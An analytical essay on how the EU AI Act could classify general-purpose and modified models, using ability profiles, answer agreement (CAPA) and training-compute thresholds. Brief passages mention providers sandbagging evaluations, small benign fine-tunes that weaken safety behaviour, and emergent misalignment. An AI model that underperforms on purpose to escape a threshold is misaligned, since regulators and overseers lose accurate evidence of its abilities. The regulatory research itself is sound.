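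These are good results for an assessor that uses 19 numbers per task. On familiar tasks, it did about as well as a language model that the researchers trained on the full text of the questions, and it did better on unseen tasks. But Burden and colleagues overstate the results when they write that ADeLe "routinely achieved AUROC scores of 0.85 or higher". Only five of the 15 models reached 0.85 on familiar tasks, and only GPT-4o did on unseen tasks.

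The lowest figure, 0.75, is probably the most relevant to regulators, because users will give a model work that resembles none of the 20 benchmarks. Most of the decline came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become the most common type of frontier model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the battery and expect a more varied set of tasks to reduce it.

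### How good is competent?

An ability score of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult level 4 tasks are for people. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scales so that about 1 person in 10^l can solve a task at level l. About 1 person in 10 could then solve a level 1 task, 1 in 1,000 a level 3 task, and 1 in 100,000 a level 5 task.

They prefer this to comparing a model with average human accuracy, because an average doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose everyone scores 50% on one benchmark, while scores on another are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that reaches three-quarters of the human average scores 37.5% on both. It does worse than everyone on the first benchmark but beats more than a third of people on the second.

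Evaluators could calibrate the lower levels fairly easily by recruiting participants online and collecting a few dozen answers to each of several hundred tasks per domain. The top levels are impossible to measure this way because too few people would succeed. At level 5, evaluators would have to test 100,000 people to expect one success, and about 300,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

Burden and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the results at middle levels and extending it upward. Evaluators could also give the hardest tasks to specialists, which would confirm that somebody can solve them but not show how rare such people are. Someone has to decide which population to use, since a science question that stumps most adults may be routine for graduates. The study recommends screening participants for education and expertise but does not choose a reference group.

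Even before calibration, the levels have more than one definition. In the JRC study, a level l task is one that 1 person in 10^l can solve. Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb is 1 in 10^(l−1), which they took from education statistics by roughly matching the levels to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. Under their more formal definition, a random group of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can solve the task, which works out at about 3 people in 10^l. A level 4 task is therefore one that 1 person in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or about 3 in 10,000 can solve, depending on the definition.

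Later work suggests that no single formula fits all the skills. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, collected human results from five sources, including the PISA school tests and the UK Biobank health study. They asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would solve each question, and compared the estimates with the ADeLe levels. If the assumption behind the scales were right, each extra level would make successful people ten times rarer. They found these factors instead:

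| Skill | How many times rarer success becomes with each level |
|---|---|
| Attention | 17.2 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 |

According to the fitted lines, people who can solve a level 4 attention task are roughly 2,000 times rarer than people who can solve a level 4 comprehension task. If that is even approximately true, averaging the domains makes little sense at present, because points on the attention and comprehension scales differ so much in size.

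The exact factors may be unreliable because each comes from a line through at most five averages, and the world population figures are estimates by language models. Romero and colleagues tested such estimates by having models infer a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. This worked very well on one set of reasoning tests. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the best model's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true results, while the subgroups' unadjusted results had an average correlation of 0.83, so the language models' adjustments may have added error there. Still, the gap between 17.2 and 1.6 is large, and the finding does not come from hostile critics, since two of the paper's authors, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, also wrote the JRC study.

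### Means, cut-offs and pass rules

Burden and colleagues consider two ways to turn the domain scores into a decision. The first is to average them and set a cut-off. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the three averages they compare are:

- arithmetic mean: (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n
- geometric mean: (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean: n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)

The three averages give different results when a model's scores are uneven. A model that scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, so it meets a cut-off of 4.0 only on the arithmetic mean. A model that scores 4 in every domain has a mean of 4.0 on all three.

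The choice of mean hardly matters in practice, because the models in the study are fairly even. For ten of the 15 models, the table shows the highest cut-off each one passes out of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, which is the same for all three means. The "distilled" models are small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Highest cut-off passed |
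|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
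| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | none |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | none |

Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a cut-off, but they write favourably of 4.0. They think models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, reach it. That example is wrong, since GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three of their means. A cut-off of 3.75 would include GPT-4o but exclude Llama 3.1 405B. A cut-off of 3.70 would include both, but Llama's arithmetic mean is only 0.05 above that of a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The study gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether a difference of that size means anything.

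The four domains leave out knowledge, which is probably a large part of why a distilled model with 14 billion parameters comes out ahead of both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Zhou and colleagues found that scores for knowledge depend mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason at length raises its scores for logic, mathematics and abstraction. The four domains therefore capture the gains from reasoning training but few of the gains from size. The reasoning models could also use up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000. A lawyer or doctor who tried both the distilled model and GPT-4o might well find GPT-4o more general.

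A more serious problem is that cut-offs between 3.0 and 4.5 look too high for the law. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, "should be considered to display significant generality". Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion parameters but scores 1.61. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT, scores below the whole range. Burden and colleagues chose the range for their experiment to limit how many models would qualify, but the recital points toward a broad class with light duties. A cut-off of 1.5 would fit the recital better, but it would exclude only two of the 15 models, both old ones from OpenAI.

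The second way to decide is to set a cut-off for each domain and count how many the model passes. Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as one possible rule, since even the best models have blind spots. This can give quite different results from an average. With a cut-off of 4.0, a model that scores 3.9 in every domain fails, while a model that scores 4.1 in three domains and 2.0 in the fourth passes, although its arithmetic mean is below 3.6.

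The study is also unclear about what to count. It has four domains, but two have two separate scores each, and the chart of pass rules counts all six scores. It does not explain how to merge, say, comprehension and expression into a single result. If an evaluator counted all six scores equally, language and reasoning would each weigh twice as much as attention.

All these rules give a provider whose model scores just above the cut-off a reason to aim for a slightly lower score, and deliberate underperformance is hard to rule out. The paper recommends controlled test environments to prevent this, and periodic reviews of the cut-off as models improve. It is not obvious why better models should change the cut-off, though, since a model that could competently do a wide range of tasks in 2025 can still do them in 2027.

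### The Commission's simpler test

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Applying this rule requires no benchmark. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the capabilities that a model must have. It chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

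The condition about outputs is a rough substitute for the four domains. In the Commission's view, a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Commission also includes image and video generators, despite their narrower range, because they can produce many kinds of pictures on request.

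The Commission's test gives developers considerably more certainty, because they can work out their position before training starts, without waiting for an evaluator to choose domains, a rating model, a human population, a type of average and a cut-off. Small companies in particular would struggle with an ADeLe evaluation, and the Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check. Its test also covers image generators, whereas the current ADeLe battery is text-only. Burden and colleagues would allow a model to demonstrate its competence through images or sound, but someone would first have to build those tests.

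However, compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, as the Commission acknowledges. Its annex lists eight unnamed models that it used to set the threshold. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which puts it below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text. That puts it above the threshold, although it may not be more capable than the first model.

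The test also catches specialised models that need a lot of compute. The guidelines include several examples trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion, because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose, because its tasks are too narrow.
- The same goes for a model that only reads text aloud, and for one that makes music from lyrics.
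- A chess model does not meet the criterion in the first place, because it generates none of the listed outputs.

These cases are easy to judge without testing a model on 16,000 tasks, since a transcription model is clearly narrow. A language model trained mainly on computer code or legal documents is harder to judge. It would pass the compute test, but its provider might argue that it lacks "significant generality". The guidelines allow for such exceptions but contain no method for deciding them.

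An ADeLe profile would be useful evidence here. If the legal model scored about as well as ordinary chatbots in all four domains, the claim that it is narrow would be hard to believe. Using ADeLe only for disputed cases would also spare most providers the cost. The Commission would still need to choose a cut-off, and it could not simply use the JRC study to convert 10^23 FLOP into an ability score. The compute axis on the study's chart runs from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP for models with up to 405 billion parameters, which must be far too low because a model with one billion parameters typically takes about 10^23 FLOP to train.

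The Commission says in a footnote that it may in future take benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

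## Measuring whether a modified model counts as new

Few general-purpose models stay as their developers first released them. Companies fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller set of examples), merge the parameters of several models into one, and distil large models by training smaller ones to imitate them. They also quantise models, storing the parameters with less numerical precision so that the models run on cheaper hardware. A software company that fine-tunes an open model on legal documents and sells the result may have made a new general-purpose model, which brings documentation and copyright duties, or only a product that uses someone else's model.

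The AI Act accepts that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models" (recital 97) and limits the modifier's duties to the modification (recital 109), but it doesn't specify how large a change makes a model new. It can also be unclear whether a change affects the model or only the system around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 policy documents and found the boundary between the two ambiguous. They would count only the architecture and the trained parameters as the model. On that definition, a company that writes new standing instructions for a chatbot, or connects it to a document archive, has changed only the system.

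In the JRC study *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, who also wrote the study on generality, propose measuring how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. This can be done directly or through proxies such as the compute and data used for the change. They don't think there is an objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. They report no experiments of their own.

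### Comparing ability profiles

The first direct method takes a model's ability scores in the four domains before and after the change, and calculates the distance between the two sets. For original scores o₁ to oₙ and altered scores a₁ to aₙ, the study considers two distances:

- L1 distance: |o₁ − a₁| + … + |oₙ − aₙ|
- Chebyshev distance: the largest single difference |oᵢ − aᵢ|

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it includes every ability and adds up over successive updates. Suppose one update raises a model's attention score by 0.4 and the next raises its reasoning score by 0.4. The L1 distance from the original is then 0.8, while the Chebyshev distance is still 0.4. With L1, a company can't stay under the threshold by spreading a large change over many small releases, as long as the regulator compares each release with the original and not with the previous version. The distances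 of individual updates no longer add up to the total if a later update reverses an earlier one.

L1 also has the weaknesses of the ability scores. It adds up levels from different skills, even though the steps between levels are unequal. And because the four domains leave out knowledge, someone could train a model on specialist virology and barely change its profile. The study uses four domains instead of the full list despite "a minor decrease in sensitivity", but the loss could be large for a regulator worried about biological weapons.

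### Comparing answers question by question

The second direct method checks whether the two models give the same answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It uses CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right, and CAPA corrects for this:

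CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If every question has k options, and the models give the right answer average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, it is

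p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as between independent models, and a negative value means less. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can assign a probability of 1 to the model's chosen answer and 0 to the other options.

In an invented example that uses this simpler version, a company fine-tunes a model and gives the original and the fine-tuned model the same 100 reasoning questions, each with four options, with 20 questions at each of five difficulty levels. Both models get 60 right.

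| Level | Original right | Altered right | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The average score and the success rate at each level haven't changed, so the ability score is the same and the L1 distance is zero. But the two versions are both right on only 45 questions and both wrong on 25. If they pick the same wrong option on 15 of those 25, they agree on 60 questions in total. The observed agreement is then 0.60, the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413, and CAPA is 0.187/0.587, or about 0.32. An unaltered copy would score 1, so CAPA detects a change that the other measures miss.

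The opposite can also happen. Suppose a second altered model gives the same answers as the original, except that it correctly answers the 11 level 4 questions the original got wrong. Its success rate at that level rises from 45% to 100%, which raises its ability score, but CAPA is still about 0.79. This model therefore counts as newer than the first altered model by ability profile, but less new by CAPA.

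Pacchiardi and colleagues describe both kinds of failure and call the choice between the methods normative. They favour ability profiles, mainly because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform. CAPA depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picks, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of benchmarks. Profiles also predict results on unfamiliar tasks fairly well, and a regulator could reuse the profiles it already uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. CAPA is better for finding changes in one chosen field.

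Another problem with CAPA as a legal test is that its formula can score identical models as unrelated. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70%, and each of three wrong answers 10%, on every question, its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A fixed cut-off would therefore classify an unsure model as new even if nobody had modified it. Evaluators could avoid this by using the simpler version, which the study considers less informative, or by first comparing the original with itself.

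The published experiments on CAPA don't help set a cut-off either, because they compare different models, not one model before and after a change. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). In a separate test of 12 pairs, a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two were less alike. CAPA therefore measures a real relationship between models, but nobody has shown what value separates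 an update from a new model.

### Estimating the change from compute and data

Testing every altered model would be slow, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also look for proxies. Some changes, such as a new file format or different chips that produce identical results, need no measurement because they can't affect behaviour. The study also sets aside better prompts, added tools and other changes to the surrounding system. For the rest, a regulator could look at the cost of the change, the compute, the amount and variety of the data, or the strength of the alteration, such as the share of parameters changed.

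No single proxy works for every kind of modification. Quantisation uses no training data and almost no compute, so the only useful proxy is its strength (the number of bits per parameter). Fine-tuning methods differ in how much compute they need to change a model's behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, needs much less than full retraining. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

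The study therefore proposes experiments for each common modification method. Researchers would apply the method to several models, vary the amount of alteration and measure how much the models' ability profiles change. If a proxy such as compute predicted that change well, the regulator could convert a threshold on ability profiles into a threshold on the proxy. In the study's example, researchers would quantise GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and test them on the ADeLe tasks. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results might not carry over to current ones.

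### The Commission's one-third rule

The European Commission chose a compute proxy in its July 2025 guidelines without waiting for such experiments. In its view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The rule doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later versions all count as the same model. The consultation draft would have applied the threshold to original providers too, but the final text limits it to downstream companies, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. Under the final text, there is therefore no new model in the example that Pacchiardi and colleagues use to introduce their study, where a provider develops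 a new version of its own model.

The threshold is relative because a given amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. A company that retrains a whole model reaches the threshold when it uses about a third as much text as the original developer did. For one model in the guidelines' annex, with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text, that is 6 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold now and calls the rule forward-looking. It could matter more as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Training after the first large run may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, according to Hacker and Holweg in *The regulation of fine-tuning*.

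A company above the threshold has to document its modification, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and summarise that data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's servers may not count as the modifier, because control over the parameters is an important factor in deciding who does.

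If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the substitute is less than 0.4% of the original compute, so a company could become a provider largely because the original developer didn't disclose that figure.

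The one-third threshold also leaves a gap for models just below the systemic-risk line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company stays below the threshold. The draft had a separate rule for such cases, which Hacker and Holweg welcomed because it would have stopped companies from splitting development between them, but the final section on modifiers omits it. The European Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since its criterion is only indicative, but its *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the test and describes new providers as exceptional.

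### Small changes that alter safety behaviour

The rule's main weakness is that a model's safety behaviour can change with very little training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened safety behaviour. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, that is 100,000 tokens, or one sixty-millionth of the 6 trillion above. Screening the data for harmful content wouldn't help, because the examples are harmless.

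Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found the effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including very light ones. Researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would suffer, so the damage may be partly foreseeable.

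The Commission can partly defend its approach, because fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing requests mostly exposes abilities it already had, and classification depends on abilities, not safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can expect someone to remove the safeguards and should assess the risk accordingly. But the guidelines give large modifiers the full duties on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk. The evidence on small changes suggests that the compute used for a change is a poor guide to whether the provider can foresee its effects.

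Ability profiles could miss changes in a model's safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on hundreds of models from three families, fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Changes in safety were largely independent of changes in capability and depended on the languages of both the training data and the test. A model could therefore keep its ability profile, pass a safety test in English and fail the same test in another language. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest adding a propensity profile, but leave that for later work.

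*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows what such a profile might look like. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and also reports capability, coherence and refusals. It pairs each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. Without this control, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a shift comes from the particular data or from fine-tuning itself.

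### Proposals since the guidelines

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it passed the threshold or the review found a major new risk. They give the example of someone who fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the fine-tuning stays below the threshold, that person has no duties under Article 55, and the original provider had no part in the change. They would also treat most distilled models as new, because a smaller model that imitates a larger one can differ from it in reliability and risk.

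Hacker and Holweg's test targets risk better than a compute threshold does, but it lacks some of the certainty that makes the Commission's rule attractive. Small companies would have to review their own changes and decide which count as "major", and a regulator might disagree. Hacker and Holweg would also apply the test to changes that leave the parameters alone, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's archive, although they expect this to matter only in extreme cases. Sun and colleagues' definition would exclude such changes.

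Hacker and Holweg also want the same line to decide who pays for damage. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. To find out who caused a harmful output, Hacker and Holweg suggest running the unmodified model on the same task, which requires that someone has kept a copy of it. If the unmodified model doesn't produce the harm with any statistical regularity, they would hold the modifier responsible.

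Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company using a high-risk AI system, such as one for recruitment, might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it can argue it made no substantial modification, even if the effect is the same.

In June 2026 the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, published Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. It mostly concerns high-risk systems, where the law compares a modified product with the one that passed the original assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems have no such assessment to serve as a baseline. An ability profile could supply part of a baseline, though the paper doesn't propose this.

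For high-risk systems, CERRE recommends criteria based on new functions and changed performance, with lists of changes that do and don't count. It would normally exempt routine updates, but suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small ones have added up to a substantial change. It also asks for guidance on modified models that a company uses only internally. These are normally exempt, but the exemption lapses if the internal process is essential to a service for others, and a back-office tool can gradually become essential in this way.

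A company that retrains a model every month produces a slightly different one each time, so repeated checks raise the question of what exactly to test. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that a test of one version doesn't describe the next, and that evaluators should measure how often a training recipe produces a bad model. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets medical device makers get advance approval for planned changes, including retraining, that meet agreed criteria. A full audit of recipes like those in the paper takes minutes to hours of compute, so an outside evaluator's main obstacle would be getting access.

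## Training compute as a first filter

The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, so compute matters beyond the one-third rule on modified models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the six JRC studies, covers how to estimate a model's compute, what to include and where to set the threshold. Its best-known recommendation is to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 make that recommendation look worse than it did in 2025.

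### Why regulators start here

Language models trained with more compute are better at predicting the next word, and Erben and colleagues show that this improvement follows a regular curve across 231 models. Compute is less closely tied to useful abilities. It roughly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks, but it predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. Someone who knows only that a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can guess how capable it is overall, but not whether it could help with a cyberattack.

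Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a benchmark needs a finished model. Outsiders can check some of the figure from the hardware without seeing the developer's code or data. Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold mostly exempts universities and small companies. A threshold in euros or dollars would have much the same effect (a 2024 estimate put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million), but the price of a FLOP falls every year, and it is unclear whether salaries and failed experiments should count toward the total.

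Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute only to find models that deserve a closer look, and use evaluations to choose appropriate safeguards. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the JRC study. Under the AI Act, though, crossing the compute threshold triggers the extra duties at once, so the provider of a wrongly flagged model faces more than an unnecessary test.

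### Two ways to estimate compute

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

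Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method uses the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so developers typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, Meta's cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months such runs usually take.

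The hardware method counts all computation on the developer's chips, whatever the training technique, and reveals fewer trade secrets. But it cannot separate two processes that share a chip, and it misses work the developer does through another company's servers. The parameter method can assign operations to each training stage but requires details of the model and its data that developers prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method on balance and want providers to report both.

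For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study combines them with a geometric mean in its main text and a harmonic mean in its annex. The choice of mean hardly matters for most models, but it could decide a close case. If the estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the legal threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, just below it.

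According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines let providers use either method, with an error margin of 30%. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 and be within the margin. That error is tolerable for a threshold meant to separate models by orders of magnitude, but a provider close to the line has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

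One piece of the JRC study's advice would open a much larger gap. In the annex, Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever the number format. But in the main text they suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet models, which store their parameters in an extremely compact form. They derive this figure from the energy each operation uses, so the adjusted formula measures electricity more than arithmetic. With that formula, a developer could do almost 38 times as much training before reaching the threshold.

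### What "cumulative" includes

The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and recital 111 extends this to activities and methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Modern training has many stages and often involves several models, so two honest developers could arrive at quite different totals. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

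1. Does it directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

Their answers for the main techniques are:

| Technique | Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (text that other models write) | Training on the data | Generating reusable data, and training the model that generates it |
| Distillation | The student's training, and the teacher's work in guiding it | The teacher's own training |
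| Mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its parts for each token) | Operations with the active parameters | The inactive parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's practice attempts and the updates that follow | Reusable sets of problems |
| Merged models | The shared base once, plus each model's separate training | The shared base a second time |
| Experiments | The final training run | Abandoned versions |

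Reinforcement learning shows why the second question is necessary. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. An evaluator who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models now learn in a similar way, by attempting problems many times. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the first large run, a shift Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier.

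Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. They leave it out because other developers can reuse the data, much like text written by people. This compute is also hard to attribute, since a developer may generate 100 answers and keep one. The Commission's guidelines count it, as PPC Land explains in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data and 8 × 10^24 to train on it, the model is below the threshold under the study's rule and above it under the Commission's. The Commission's reading fits the law better because, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation.

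Distillation creates a similar problem. A small model can learn many abilities from a large teacher model while its own compute total stays low, because the teacher's training does not count toward it. But including that training would overstate the student's abilities, and the same teacher may have many students. The study's annex lists distillation as an unsolved problem.

The rules for combining models are also inconsistent. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and builds them into one mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, so the total would be 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way. But if the developer joined separately trained models for text, images and sound, the total under the annex would be the sum of their compute.

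They would also let providers leave out minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. A provider could thus reduce a model's counted compute from 1.2 × 10^25 to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The exemption saves paperwork, but it would be safer to deny it to providers whose total is near the threshold.

### When to notify

The two-week deadline for notification depends on when a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues divide the development of a model into six points:

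| Point | Time relative to training | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | Approximate size and maximum available compute |
| Design | 1–3 months before | Architecture and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested settings and a better estimate |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and a reliable estimate |
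| Start | Day 0 | First measurements |
| Completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Actual compute |

They choose the point when the developer commits resources, because the estimate is reliable by then but the developer has not yet spent most of the money. The exact timing is less clear. In the table, this point comes no more than two weeks before training. According to the study's summary, developers know one to three weeks before training, yet the recommended first notification is three to four weeks before. If a provider knows one to three weeks ahead and takes its full two weeks to notify, the notification arrives between a week before training starts and a week after.

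Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the AI Office in stages, because an early notification contains little information about risk. The provider would first report its chips, expected utilisation, estimation method and timetable. It would submit more detail once training is complete, and again when the model is final. The AI Office could use the months between these stages to find experts and prepare tests.

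This schedule assumes a single large training run with a clear start. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, release it, and decide months later to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would require notification once the developer is reasonably certain that the total will pass the threshold. For a model that is updated continuously, they suggest requiring it when the developer commits to a programme that will pass the threshold within a set period.

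### Checking a declared figure

A provider might report too little compute or hide a training run. The easiest check on a reported figure is to compare the two estimates with each other and with the electricity the provider used. The AI Office can already request the necessary documents. But Erben and colleagues give a difference of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible gap. That margin is far too wide near the threshold, because a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^25 is off by less than a factor of six. A dishonest provider could also adjust both estimates to match, and comparing documents would not expose this.

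Companies that rent out data centres could provide independent evidence of training compute, because they record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. These records normally give an upper limit, since the customer may have done other work on the same chips. They are less useful if the developer and the data centre belong to the same company, or if the developer splits the work among several suppliers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office would often need help from foreign governments or voluntary cooperation.

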